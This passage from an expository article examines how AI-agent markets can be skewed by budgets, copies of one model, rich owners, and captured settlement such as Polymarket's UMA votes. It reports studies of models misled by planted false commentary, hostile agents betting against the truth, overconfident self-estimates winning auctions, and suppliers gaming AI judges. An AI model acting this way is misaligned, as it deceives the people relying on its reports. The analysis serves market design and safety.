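If the clinic sold 40 of its 50 credits to the firm, the clinic would again have 10 and the firm 90, and the firm would get back its 80 mornings. The clinic would sell only if it preferred the money, so a ban on such sales could leave both worse off by their own judgement. But the clinic's patients, who would wait longer, have no say in the sale. The clinic could also get around a ban by running the firm's requests under its own name. Tomašev and colleagues want oversight of exchanges between agent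 currencies and ordinary money, although they think a currency with no connection to the outside economy would be useless.

Saving credits helps the clinic prepare for emergencies, but it also lets a supplier build up an advantage for a contest. If everyone received 50 credits a quarter and the supplier spent nothing for three quarters, it would enter the fourth with 200. Under proportional sharing, it would get 80% of the capacity against a rival with 50, just when the network was choosing between A and B. Expiry dates would prevent this but would also wipe out the clinic's reserve, so a cap on savings may be a better compromise. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes currencies that keep circulating so that the system can run indefinitely without fresh budgets, but circulation alone would not stop someone from hoarding.

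Allies can also pool their credits. Harris and colleagues leave collusion to future work, and Lovén and colleagues offer no protection against groups that misreport together. *Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) describes a simpler method, which serves whichever requester has won least so far relative to their fair share. It guarantees each user half of what they would get if they could freely choose their fair share of the rounds, whatever the others do. The clinic would keep that half even if everyone else worked together, as long as the allies were not extra accounts held by one participant, each with its own fair share.

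Budgets, like position limits, therefore have to apply to people rather than agents. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that people without agents would still get nothing from the auction.

They also concede that a more capable agent may bid better or do more with the same resources. If two users each receive 50 hours and one agent tests triage software twice as fast, the result can still pass the envy test, because the test compares only resources and not what people achieve with them. In a decision market, the faster agent's extra knowledge could improve the choice, so cutting its budget would be counterproductive. The case for adjusting budgets is stronger when agents compete for something their users need, such as a medical appointment.

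### Who profits when agents buy each other's work

Agents can also trade unfinished work. In the system that Gemp and colleagues published in October 2026, an agent buys a partly completed task at auction, does one step, and auctions the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the customer's reward. Each agent's profit is what it receives minus both what it paid for the task and the cost of running its model.

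Suppose a finished answer earns 10 units, and two agents can complete the last step at costs of 1 and 3. The task is worth 9 units to the first agent and 7 to the second, so the first can win by bidding just over 7 and keep almost 2. If an exact copy of the first agent also bid, the price would rise to 9 and the profit would fall to zero. With no rival, the first agent could bid almost nothing and keep nearly 9, but then the agents that did the earlier steps could not cover their costs.

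Gemp and colleagues observed this collapse in a simulated chain of translators. When each step had only one possible buyer, earlier agents went bankrupt, which left other steps with a single buyer until the whole chain failed. Adding rivals with slightly different costs restored the chain, and as the number of rivals grew, profit margins shrank and more tasks succeeded. The profit therefore goes to agents with an advantage over their nearest rival, such as a cheaper model or exclusive data. Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, likewise find that auctions in which winners pay their own bids waste less value when several bidders are nearly as good as the best. They expect such close competition to be common, because companies often turn their best models into cheaper ones that perform similarly.

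The market's advantage over a single AI controller depended on the task:

| Task | Controller, same small model | Controller, larger model | Market of small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research across four publishers | 48.4% correct, 0.03 cents | 78.8%, 1.06 cents | 73.4%, 0.10 cents |
| Questions on ten short texts | 84.8%, 0.04 cents | 91.2%, 1.68 cents | 85.0%, 0.34 cents |

On the second task, the market cost about eight times as much as the small controller and was no more accurate. Most of its cost came from a central model that rated how useful each agent's next step would be. Agents based their bids on these ratings, so whoever controlled that model could influence which agents won. When the agents instead used a standard reinforcement-learning method to set their bids, the success rate on the first task fell from 73% to 40%.

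Gemp and colleagues varied the agents' costs, data and instructions, but not their starting wealth, and they did not test malicious bidding or collusion. A rich company could try to overpay at one step until its rivals left, then pay almost nothing for the work it bought. The translation experiment suggests its suppliers would then go bankrupt. The company could therefore shut down the whole chain, but it might not profit for long.

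## Stronger models and many copies of one model

Even with equal budgets, a market is unequal if some participants have better agents. One agent may bargain or forecast better than its rivals, and its owner may also run many copies of it.

### A market where everyone had $100

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test of unequal agents that used real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees each received a $100 budget. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how they wanted their agents to bargain. The agents then posted offers and haggled on the office messaging system without consulting the employees.

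Anthropic ran four versions of the market at the same time. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees learned only afterwards how the versions differed and which one was real. In the real version, which used only Opus, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

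The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good.

| | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
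| Price paid for the same item | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The average item sold for about $20, so the weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of the price on each deal. In one case, an Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

Some employees asked their agents to bargain aggressively, but this had no detectable effect. Aggressive sellers received about $6 more per item, mostly because they had set higher asking prices. After adjusting for asking price, the difference was about $1 and no longer statistically significant. Aggressive buyers did not pay less.

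Employees barely noticed the gap between the models. They rated the fairness of deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 the Haiku results, but that sample is too small to rule out a real preference. The survey also showed people their results from all four markets. Someone who saw only one would have even less chance of spotting a bad deal.

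The traders were colleagues who volunteered, the stakes were low, and nobody was trying to trick anyone else's agent. The price estimates also cover only completed deals, so they may overstate the advantage if Opus agents were better at choosing which deals to pursue.

### What makes an agent a better negotiator

In simulations with other models, weaker agents also got worse prices. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over real products such as cars and electronics. When selling to the strong model DeepSeek-R1, three weaker models got prices 9.5% lower on average than DeepSeek-R1 got when selling to itself. A seller's profit would fall by a larger percentage, since its costs stay the same. Weaker buyers paid about 2% more. Some also revealed a generous budget when the seller asked and then paid more than the list price, so having more money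 to spend made their deals worse.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, found that a more capable model does not always win the larger share of the gains from a deal. They ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's strongest Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains as a seller, less than the top models from OpenAI and Google. The weakest group of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest group never did.

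The biggest influence on how agents split the gains was how patient they were told to be, which accounted for 90% of the variation the experiment could explain. Instructions also mattered in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025), which ran about 120,000 negotiations between GPT-4o-mini agents using instructions written by 253 people. Warm agents reached more deals, while dominant agents got more from the deals they reached. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) found that results varied at least as much between agents as between people negotiating for themselves, partly because some people are better at instructing an agent.

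These findings don't necessarily contradict Anthropic's. Vaccaro's competitors could test and revise their instructions, whereas the employees gave one short interview. Telling an agent to "negotiate hard" may be a weak strategy.

A company with enough money could also train an agent for one market. In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a seller trained this way captured more of the available profit than general models such as GPT-5.4, which tended to concede too much.

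A stronger agent's knowledge can improve the choice in the hospital's decision market, unlike in haggling over a price, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The danger in the decision market is greater when one owner runs many agents that all know the same thing.

### How many forecasters are forty copies?

Begin and colleagues measured how much copies of one model add to a market. Suppose N forecasters are equally accurate, each one's error has variance σ², and the correlation between any two errors is ρ. The variance of their average error is

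σ² × (1 + (N − 1) × ρ) / N

With n independent forecasters, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

The researchers found a correlation of about 0.70 between copies of the small model Llama 3.1 8B. Ten copies are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4 independent forecasters. Forty copies are also equivalent to about 1.4, and no number of copies can exceed 1/0.70, or about 1.43.

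In the experiment, the copies traded in an LMSR market with the liquidity parameter b set to 100. Each question had one right answer and one wrong one, and many of the wrong answers were popular misconceptions. With ten honest agents, the market was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for an agent working alone, a difference within the margin of error. In a separate test with 5, 10, 20 and 40 agents, accuracy stayed between 66.0% and 69.6%.

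Part of the correlation comes from preference training, in which a model learns to produce answers that people or other models rate more highly. For one family of models with 8 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. Using different model families lowered the correlation to an average of 0.40, which makes ten agents worth about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered their correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

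The choice of questions may have inflated these correlations, because models learn popular misconceptions from much the same text. But stronger models' forecasts of future events are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.77 between different models. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models' probabilities for 104 football matches had an average correlation of 0.943, and averaging their forecasts barely improved accuracy.

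Some of this overlap is harmless. Two perfect forecasters would give the same probabilities, and the same upsets would surprise them both. Overlap is a problem when it comes from a shared mistake that someone else could have corrected. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, found that the best combinations used models that were both accurate and different from one another. Grok 4 was especially useful because its forecasts were less like those of other leading models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) adds that giving agents different evidence helps prevent herding.

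### Most of the money, little of the information

A market that gives every agent the same budget can end up less accurate after copies join. Suppose ten engineers with independent views each have 100 units to bet in the hospital's market. A company then enters 40 copies of one agent, also with 100 units each. Each copy is as accurate as an engineer, and the copies' errors have a correlation of 0.70 with each other and none with the engineers' errors. If the price is the average belief weighted by wealth, as among Kelly bettors, the market is worth the following number of independent forecasters:

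| | Copies' share of the money | Effective forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | 0% | 10.0 |
| 100 units for each account | 80% | 2.2 |
| 100 units for each person or company | 9% | 11.3 |
| Most accurate weighting | 12% | 11.4 |

The 40 copies have useful information and would improve the price if they had the right weight. But they hold 80% of the money, so the price mostly reflects their one shared view instead of the engineers' ten. This can happen even if the company is not trying to manipulate anything and no copy is worse than an engineer. In this example, limiting each owner's total budget almost entirely solves the problem, even though the hospital does not know how similar the copies are.

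Copies can also be hostile. Begin and colleagues told some agents to work out the right answer and bet against it. They compared the market with a debate, in which agents read one another's arguments before answering:

| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market accuracy | Debate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The market held up better against a hostile majority, though its 59.6% accuracy was not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. It may have helped that agents kept their winnings from one question to the next, because a hostile agent loses money whenever it identifies the truth and bets against it.

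When the researchers programmed hostile agents not to bet if the right answer's price was above 0.65, accuracy rose to 77.2% with eight hostile agents and 75.2% with nine. These agents skipped almost half their trades. A supplier who stood to win or lose a 5,000-unit contract would have good reason to keep betting, so this result is little evidence of how well the hospital's market would resist such a supplier. Begin and colleagues also warn that their agents' extreme confidence exaggerated the effect.

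### Winning by overestimating oneself

An agent can also gain influence by misjudging its own ability. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, showed six models 93 software tasks. For each task, they asked the model how likely it was to succeed and how many tokens it would use. Three of the models had exactly the same success rate but very different expectations:

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
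|---|---|---|---|
| Expected success rate | 92.9% | 76.5% | 63.2% |
| Actual success rate | 80.6% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| Expected tokens per task | 1,801 | 14,774 | 2,909 |
| Actual tokens per task | 55,969 | 35,820 | 25,036 |
| Simulated auctions won | 84.6% | 28.2% | 5.4% |

In the simulated auctions, each model offered to do a task for a certain payment and won if its offer was below a random limit between $0 and $1. The researchers calculated the offers from the models' own estimates, with a $2 penalty for failure:

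offer = (token cost + 2 × (1 − p)) / p

Here p is the model's stated chance of success. Ignoring token costs, a model with the true success rate of 80.6% should ask for $0.48. Gemini's average estimate implies an offer of $0.15, and GPT-5.2's implies $1.16, which is above the highest possible limit. If the hospital assigned work to AI systems this way, an overconfident system could win most of it without being better or richer than the others.

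Fradkin and Krishnan then gave each model a summary of its past results. The models' forecasts improved, but the auctions' profits still fell almost as far short of what perfect self-knowledge would have produced. They also let the six models bid for 50 real tasks. The models solved 29 in one run and 23 in a repeat under the same conditions, mainly because Gemini's aggressive bids crowded out models better suited to the tasks. When a central model assigned the tasks instead, 27 were solved, so the experiment does not show that bidding is better than central control.

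### Traders that share information and mistakes

Copies that agree can be useful when they have good information. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) simulated trading in an asset whose true value rose from 100 to 120 and then fell to 90. As language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random, the price followed the true value more closely. The models received a signal of that value, so their task was much easier than judging triage software.

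The researchers then showed every model the same false commentary, claiming that the signal was 25% to 30% too high. When only models were trading, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline. The share of trades that pushed the price in the right direction fell from 100% with harmless commentary to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6. The commentary told models to trade on the lower value, so the test may partly measure how readily they follow instructions.

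An attacker can do this without putting money into the market. A company selling model B could publish misleading test reports and wait for other people's agents to read them and buy. Neither position limits nor checks on who owns each account would stop this, because the agents would belong to independent people.

More capable models may also trade more alike. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and set aside the part of each trade that corrected a wrong price. The remaining parts were more similar between more capable models. Averaging any number of models would remove only about half of the variation in these remaining parts. With only seven models, however, a few unusual ones could account for much of the trend.

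A capable trader does not always correct other traders' mistakes. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for predicting the price of an asset worth 60, where higher predictions pushed the price up. When only copies of Gemini-3-Flash traded, they always predicted 60. When one copy joined five agents using Qwen3-14B, a model that tends to create bubbles, it began predicting what the others would do and followed the trend. It earned an average of 535.5 points per round, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents, and made the price more volatile. In another test with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of the runs, although only two of the six models formed them when trading with their own copies.

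The hospital's market is less vulnerable to bubbles because its shares pay according to how the triage model performs. Someone who buys overpriced shares in B has to sell them before the close or expect a loss. But prices may still swing just before the hospital decides, and B might win because the market happened to close during a bubble.

### Can winnings buy more winnings?

A rich owner could buy computing power, use it to make better forecasts, and spend the profits on still more computing power. This loop is worrying mainly because research costs the same however much its owner can bet. Suppose 20 units of computing time reveal that an event priced at 0.50 has a true chance of 0.60. On a large exchange where bets barely move the price, a Kelly bettor would stake a fifth of their wealth and expect a profit of 4% of it. A trader with 10,000 units would expect to make 400, which easily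 covers the research, but a trader with 100 units would expect to make only 4 and would do better to skip it.

Some evidence supports the separate steps of the loop. In Qian's small market, almost all the money went to the best-informed agent. Fradkin and Krishnan found that GPT-5.2 solved 35 of 50 software tasks, up from 24, when they gave it twice as much time and a different way of running its work. Sharp and colleagues describe a similar loop in which companies with better agents attract more users, whose data improve the agents further. But none of these studies let agents spend their winnings on computing power, so the full loop remains a hypothesis.

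Better forecasts do not guarantee a profit either. In *PredictionMarketBench* (2026), which replayed trading from real prediction markets, the small model GPT-4.1 nano lost more money than an agent that traded at random, partly because it traded far more often.

Returns to research may also diminish quickly. The extra 11 tasks that GPT-5.2 solved took about 74 times as many tokens. In the hospital's market with b at 100, suppose a cheap study puts B's chance at 0.70, and one that costs ten times as much shows it is actually 0.75. Moving the price from 0.70 to 0.75 earns only 0.6 units on average. The more expensive study would pay for itself only if its owner could use the result in many markets or a much larger one.

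The traders' combined winnings are also limited to the 69 units that the hospital stands to lose each quarter. If six agents each spend 20 units on research, they must lose money as a group. One of them can still grow rich, but only at the expense of the others, who may then stop trading.

Spending the winnings on more copies of the same agent wouldn't help an owner either. Once the first copy has moved the price to its estimate, the others have nothing left to correct. Extra copies can earn back their cost only by finding something the first one missed or by helping their owner get around a limit on each account.

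Falling computing prices would help poorer traders catch up only if extra computing power made little difference beyond a level that everyone could afford, because richer traders could still buy more. Cheaper computing would not help much if the rich trader's advantage came from private data. If the company selling B has years of patient records that nobody else can see, an engineer with unlimited computing power may still be unable to match its forecasts.

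## Who decides how the bets pay out

An agent with better forecasts profits only if whoever settles the bets declares the right outcome. Settlement comes after the hospital network has chosen a triage model, but it still affects the choice because traders anticipate it. Suppose model A's true chance of meeting its target is 0.70 and model B's is 0.50, but B's supplier has a 60% chance of getting a failure recorded as a success. A share in B is then worth 0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80. Traders who know this will buy B until its price reaches 0.80, above A's 0.70, and the network will deploy the worse model.

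The supplier doesn't have to place any bets. Well-informed traders can usually make money by correcting a price that a manipulator has pushed too high, but here they make money by raising it, because shares pay according to the verdict. More liquidity or stricter limits on each trader would not help.

### A vote weighted by tokens

Polymarket leaves contested outcomes to UMA, a service whose users vote with a digital token. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* and The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describe the main steps:

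1. After the event, someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750.
2. Anyone can challenge the proposal by posting an equal bond within a set period of between two hours and two days. If nobody does, the outcome is final.
3. After a first challenge, someone can make a new proposal. A second challenge sends the question to a vote.
4. People who have deposited UMA tokens vote in secret over two to four days. Votes count in proportion to deposits, and an answer needs 65% of the voting weight to win.
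5. Voters who backed a losing answer or failed to vote lose part of their deposit.

Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 of these votes and found that 54% ended with the verdict that the proposal had come too early.

The last step penalizes anyone who disagrees with the majority, even if the majority is wrong. When the truth is obvious, voters expect each other to vote for it. But Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025), in *SoK*, point out that voters may be afraid to tell the truth if they can see a large holder backing a false answer. Secret ballots offer limited protection because token holders argue about disputes in an online chatroom, according to Bloomberg Law's *Millions on Polymarket Decided by Anonymous Crypto Holders* (2025).

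In March 2025, a Polymarket market on whether Ukraine would agree to a US mineral deal before April had about $7 million in trading. Ukraine had not agreed to any deal that met the market's rules. Someone proposed "Yes" anyway, someone else challenged it, and the UMA voters chose "Yes". Polymarket called the episode unprecedented. Rahman and colleagues cite it as an example of large holders swaying other voters.

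### What it costs to buy the verdict

Liu and colleagues state the condition for a safe vote. The tokens needed to control it must be worth at least as much as an attacker could gain from a false outcome:

0.65 × value of all deposited tokens ≥ gain from a false outcome

Suppose voters have deposited tokens worth $40 million, and controlling the vote takes 65% of them, or $26 million. Once it is clear that a market should settle as "No", an attacker can buy "Yes" shares for almost nothing and then vote "Yes". If those shares would pay $30 million, the attack is worth more than the tokens it requires. The market would be safe only if voters had deposited at least $30 million/0.65, or about $46 million.

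A successful attack would also cost far less than $26 million. UMA would not penalise the attacker for voting with the majority, and the attacker could sell the tokens afterwards. If the scandal cut the token's price by 20%, the loss would be $5.2 million, so attacking a much smaller market could be profitable. The next attack would then be cheaper, as Rahman and colleagues note, because controlling the vote would take only $20.8 million.

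The same tokens also protect many markets at once. Controlling the votes takes $26 million, so two markets that could each pay an attacker $20 million look safe separately. But an attacker could use the same tokens to corrupt both and gain $40 million.

Liu and colleagues checked 3,029 disputed markets, treating the value of open bets as the amount an attacker could gain. In 24 of them, this exceeded the value of the tokens needed, so an attack would have been profitable even if the attacker lost every token. Open bets overstate the gain when an attacker cannot get hold of all the losing shares. In a decision market, they can also understate it. If a favourable verdict on B would win its supplier a renewal worth 5,000 units, the supplier's possible gain includes that amount, even when the bets come to only 100.

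### Who holds the votes

An attacker may already own enough tokens to decide a vote. Rahman and colleagues found that the five largest UMA wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and the largest 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to decide any question if their owners voted together.

In May 2026, a Wall Street Journal investigation of the voters, *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026), counted more than 1,150 disputed bets since January. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast over half of the votes, according to The Defiant's summary of the investigation. At least 60% of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about a fifth of disputes, at least one voter had money on the outcome. A Bloomberg analysis that month found that nine wallets held half of the voting power, according to CryptoRank's *Nine Wallets Hold Decisive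 Power Over Polymarket Dispute Outcomes, Report Finds*.

These figures show that voters can profit from false verdicts, but not how often they do. A voter with a tiny deposit and a $20 bet would count as having a stake. But one person may own several wallets, so power could be more concentrated than it looks.

Polymarket told the Journal that 0.2% of contracts trigger disputes, according to Webull. That low rate is a good reason to doubt that most verdicts are arbitrary, but it is less reassuring about capture, because an attacker can choose which market to dispute and will prefer one with a lot of money in it. In April 2026, traders contested 230 contracts with more than $1 billion in trading volume, according to Briefs (2026).

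A large majority is also weak evidence that a ruling is correct, because voters lose money by being in the minority and so have a reason to join whichever side they expect to win. In June 2026, 98.6% of the voting power backed "No" on whether the company Strategy had sold any bitcoin by 31 May, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Strategy had sold some before the deadline but disclosed it afterwards, and traders disagreed about whether that counted.

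Reform has been slow. CryptoRank reported that Risk Labs, the organisation behind UMA, had paused its promised governance changes. Vigna (2026) described in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* a July lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's settlement process is open to manipulation. Smith (2026) reported in *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets* that in October Polymarket was testing new software in which oracles, the services that supply outcomes, are modular. This could make UMA easier to replace, but it does not by itself change who decides how bets pay out.

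### Exchanges and panels

Kalshi settles its own markets. Its staff check a source named in advance, such as an official statistic, and a committee handles ambiguous cases. Nobody can buy votes, but traders have to trust one company. A Kalshi spokesperson told Devor (2026) that the company avoids disputes by writing contracts that cover every possible event. But according to Fortune's *Polymarket* news page, Kalshi called Cardi B's cameo at the 2026 Super Bowl ambiguous, while Polymarket paid out on it.

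The hospital network has a financial interest in the outcome because it funds the automated market maker, whereas an exchange usually has little because the losing traders pay the winners. If traders raise the price of B from 0.50 to 0.80 with b at 100, they hold about 139 shares, and the network saves 139 units by declaring that B missed its target. Its managers might instead want to declare that B met the target, to show that they chose well. The network would do better to hire someone to judge the outcome who neither pays for the bets nor has to defend the choice.

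A randomly drawn panel could also decide how the bets pay out, and Rahman and colleagues favour drawing a larger one on appeal. If a supplier had bribed 30% of the eligible panellists, they would form a majority on about 16% of panels of five but only 2.6% of panels of 21. If it had bribed 60%, the supplier would be more likely to win with the larger panel, so appeals help only when most of the pool is honest.

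Liu and colleagues would keep the token vote but add a trusted reviewer. Anyone who thought a verdict was wrong could post a bond to appeal. The payout would stand, but voters who had backed a false answer would lose their tokens, and the traders they harmed would receive compensation. A market would go to a vote only if voters had committed enough tokens to make an attack unprofitable. The reviewer would settle markets too large for the voters to protect.

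In a simulation of this system based on past Polymarket disputes, a reward of about $120 would attract enough voters for 99% of the markets that could go to a vote, if checking the facts cost each voter about $1. The proof for the system assumes that someone appeals every corrupt verdict and that the reviewer judges every appeal correctly, so the system still depends on a person or institution that nobody can buy.

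### Language models as judges

Language models can settle simple questions cheaply. UMA has a bot that is right about 90% of the time and costs half a cent per question, according to *Design and Evaluation*. Rahman and colleagues cite a 2025 study by the oracle company Chainlink, in which models answered 89.3% of 1,660 Polymarket questions correctly. The models were right on 99.7% of sports questions but only 84.3% of political ones.

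In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) gave 259 disputed markets to five models that could search the web. The models agreed with UMA's final verdict in 71% to 90% of cases. These figures measure agreement with UMA even where UMA was wrong, so a model that rejected the false verdict on the Ukrainian mineral deal would have scored lower.

*Design and Evaluation* tested three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions, giving all three the same search results. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and combining the models' votes, weighted by confidence, raised this only to 83.4%. The models often got the same questions wrong, and the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When the models were shown each other's reasoning, accuracy fell to 76%, because models switched to wrong answers that others had given with confidence.

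A hospital could let models settle the easy cases and send the rest to people. All three models agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were right on 97.9% of those. The overall results imply that they were right on only about 71% of the others. They also did much worse on questions about companies (58%) than on questions about sport (93%), and a question about whether a supplier's software worked is probably more like a question about companies.

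Stronger models would probably make fewer mistakes, but these tests measured ordinary errors, not resistance to deception. A supplier with access to the judge's model could rewrite its performance report until the model accepted it. A better model would not remove this problem if the supplier could test reports on it too.

### Markets that settle themselves

Some designs need no judge, such as a market that declares an outcome once its price has stayed at 0.99 or above for a set time. Rahman and colleagues consider this rule too fragile to use alone. With b at 100, B's supplier could push the price from 0.50 to 0.99 for 391 units if nobody traded against it. The supplier's shares would then pay about 460 units, a profit of almost 70, however badly B performed.

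A more sophisticated design, by Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, pays traders for predicting each other. As Brown and McCormick explain, traders report their estimates one after another, and the market closes at a random moment. The market scores earlier reports against the last one, but pays the final few traders a flat fee. Nobody knows who will be last, so each trader can assume that someone better informed will follow. A trader's own honest estimate is the best prediction they can make of that person's estimate, so reporting it is profitable even if nobody ever observes the outcome.

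This argument requires traders to start from the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. They must also have no stake in the result, and their predictions must not affect it. The hospital's market fails the last two conditions, because suppliers want the contract and the prices determine who gets it. The random close would not stop a supplier with many accounts either, because a supplier that controlled half of all accounts would have about a 50% chance of making the last report.

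The network could let trusted auditors trade last and use their estimate as the reference. This could work for goals that nobody can measure directly, but the auditors would then decide how the bets pay out.

### Who measures whether the AI worked

Even an honest judge will settle a bet wrongly if someone distorts the measurement it depends on. Polymarket offers five-minute bets on the price of bitcoin, which settle automatically from a price feed. Researchers examined about 16,000 of these contracts and found bursts of bitcoin trading on the exchange Binance in the final seconds, according to CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026). They estimated that this trading shifted about $1.28 million from ordinary users to more sophisticated traders over two months. The traders didn't have to tamper with the feed, because it correctly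 reported a price they had moved.

A triage model can influence its own measured accuracy without anyone intending it to. Suppose B ranks 900 of 1,000 patients correctly, so it misses a target of 92%. If 30 of the patients it wrongly ranked as less urgent go home before a doctor sees them, they may never enter the records. B's measured accuracy is then 900/970, or 92.8%, which appears to meet the target. Doctors may also be more likely to call a patient urgent after seeing that B did.

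The network could give a random sample of all arrivals, including those who left, to doctors who have not seen B's rankings. The sample has to be fairly large, because a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score at least 92% in about a third of samples of 100 cases, but in only about a tenth of samples of 400. The supplier should not be able to choose the cases or find out beforehand which ones the doctors will check.

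Delay gives a supplier more time to influence the result. If the network wanted to know which model would help patients most over five years, traders would have to leave their money in the market that long, and few would bother. By then, the supplier might also run the system that records the results. If a token vote settled the bets, it would have to be safe from manipulation on the day of the verdict, when the tokens might be worth much less. Settling the bets on first-quarter accuracy avoids these problems, but the supplier could then tune B for that quarter at the expense of later ones.

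Vague goals allow a supplier to win without falsifying anything. Some of Polymarket's largest disputes have been about the meaning of a word. One market with over $200 million in trading depended on whether the Ukrainian president's outfit was a "suit". Another, worth $345 million, stalled over whether an interim agreement between the US and Iran was "permanent" (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*). If the hospital's goal were "better care", B's supplier could argue for whichever meaning suited its results. The penalties that Liu and colleagues propose would not help, because nobody can prove a voter wrong when a question has no single correct answer.

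A supplier may also control the event being bet on. Traders bet $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its US exchange by the end of 2025, then disagreed about whether opening it to a few testers made it "live", according to Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025). B's supplier could similarly release an update halfway through the quarter and claim that only the new version's results should count.

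Careful wording would prevent some of these disputes, but perhaps not most. Wen and colleagues showed four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which had led to disputes. The best model classified only 57% of the markets correctly, when guessing would have achieved 50%. They conclude that disputes come mainly from events and conflicting evidence. UMA's many premature proposals support this view, since they depend more on when someone proposes an outcome than on how the rules describe it.

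The network still needs to specify the data, the auditor and the deadline before trading opens, and decide what to do about missing records. If it refunds all bets when nobody can verify the result, a supplier that bet on B and now expects it to fail could get its money back by losing the records. When the supplier is responsible for keeping the records, the network should count each missing one as an error.

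## Testing a market before relying on it

The settlement rules complete the hospital network's design, but the network has little idea how well the market would work. It makes only four decisions a year, so it would find weaknesses too slowly by running the market. The network can learn more by simulating the market and then auditing the design with its own figures.

### A whale in a simulated market

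Smart and colleagues simulated 100 traders betting on an election over 100 rounds. In each round, every trader gets a noisy reading of the true state of the race and combines it with their old belief, which gets about 30% of the weight. Each then places the bet that suits their budget and attitude to risk. If buyers outweigh sellers, the price rises for the next round.

The researchers added a whale who always valued the contract at 0.10 too much, and ran the simulation 100 times for each share of the money the whale might hold. The whale needed about 40% of the money to distort the price noticeably. In a simplified version of the model, the lasting distortion is

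price error = whale's share of the money × whale's error

A trader who has 40% of the money and an error of 0.10 makes the price wrong by 0.04. But 40% is not a general safety threshold, because a trader with a larger error needs less money to distort the price by the same amount. Suppose model A leads model B by 0.70 to 0.62 and both prices are right. A trader who bets as if B were certain to succeed is wrong by 0.38, and needs about 21% of the money to close the gap of 0.08.

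The distortion lasts longer when traders herd, that is, treat the current price as evidence. In the simulations, moderate herding barely slowed the recovery, while extreme herding slowed it and made the price swing back and forth. The researchers' equations suggest a steeper effect. If each round closes a tenth of the gap between the price and the average belief, an error in the price halves in 7 rounds when traders ignore the price, 16 when they give it half the weight in their beliefs, and 91 when they give it 90%. Slow learning also prolongs the error. If traders who give the price half the weight also trust their old belief nine times as much as a new reading, the error takes 69 rounds to halve instead of 16.

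The model has no automated market maker, and its whale has no outside stake. Prices don't affect the outcome, and there is only one market, so nobody can profit from refunds on a rejected option. Its traders also get a new reading of the truth every round. The hospital's traders might see one test report a quarter, so their market could recover much more slowly, as the Manifold markets did after Rasooly and Rozzi pushed their prices.

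### A testbed for AI agents

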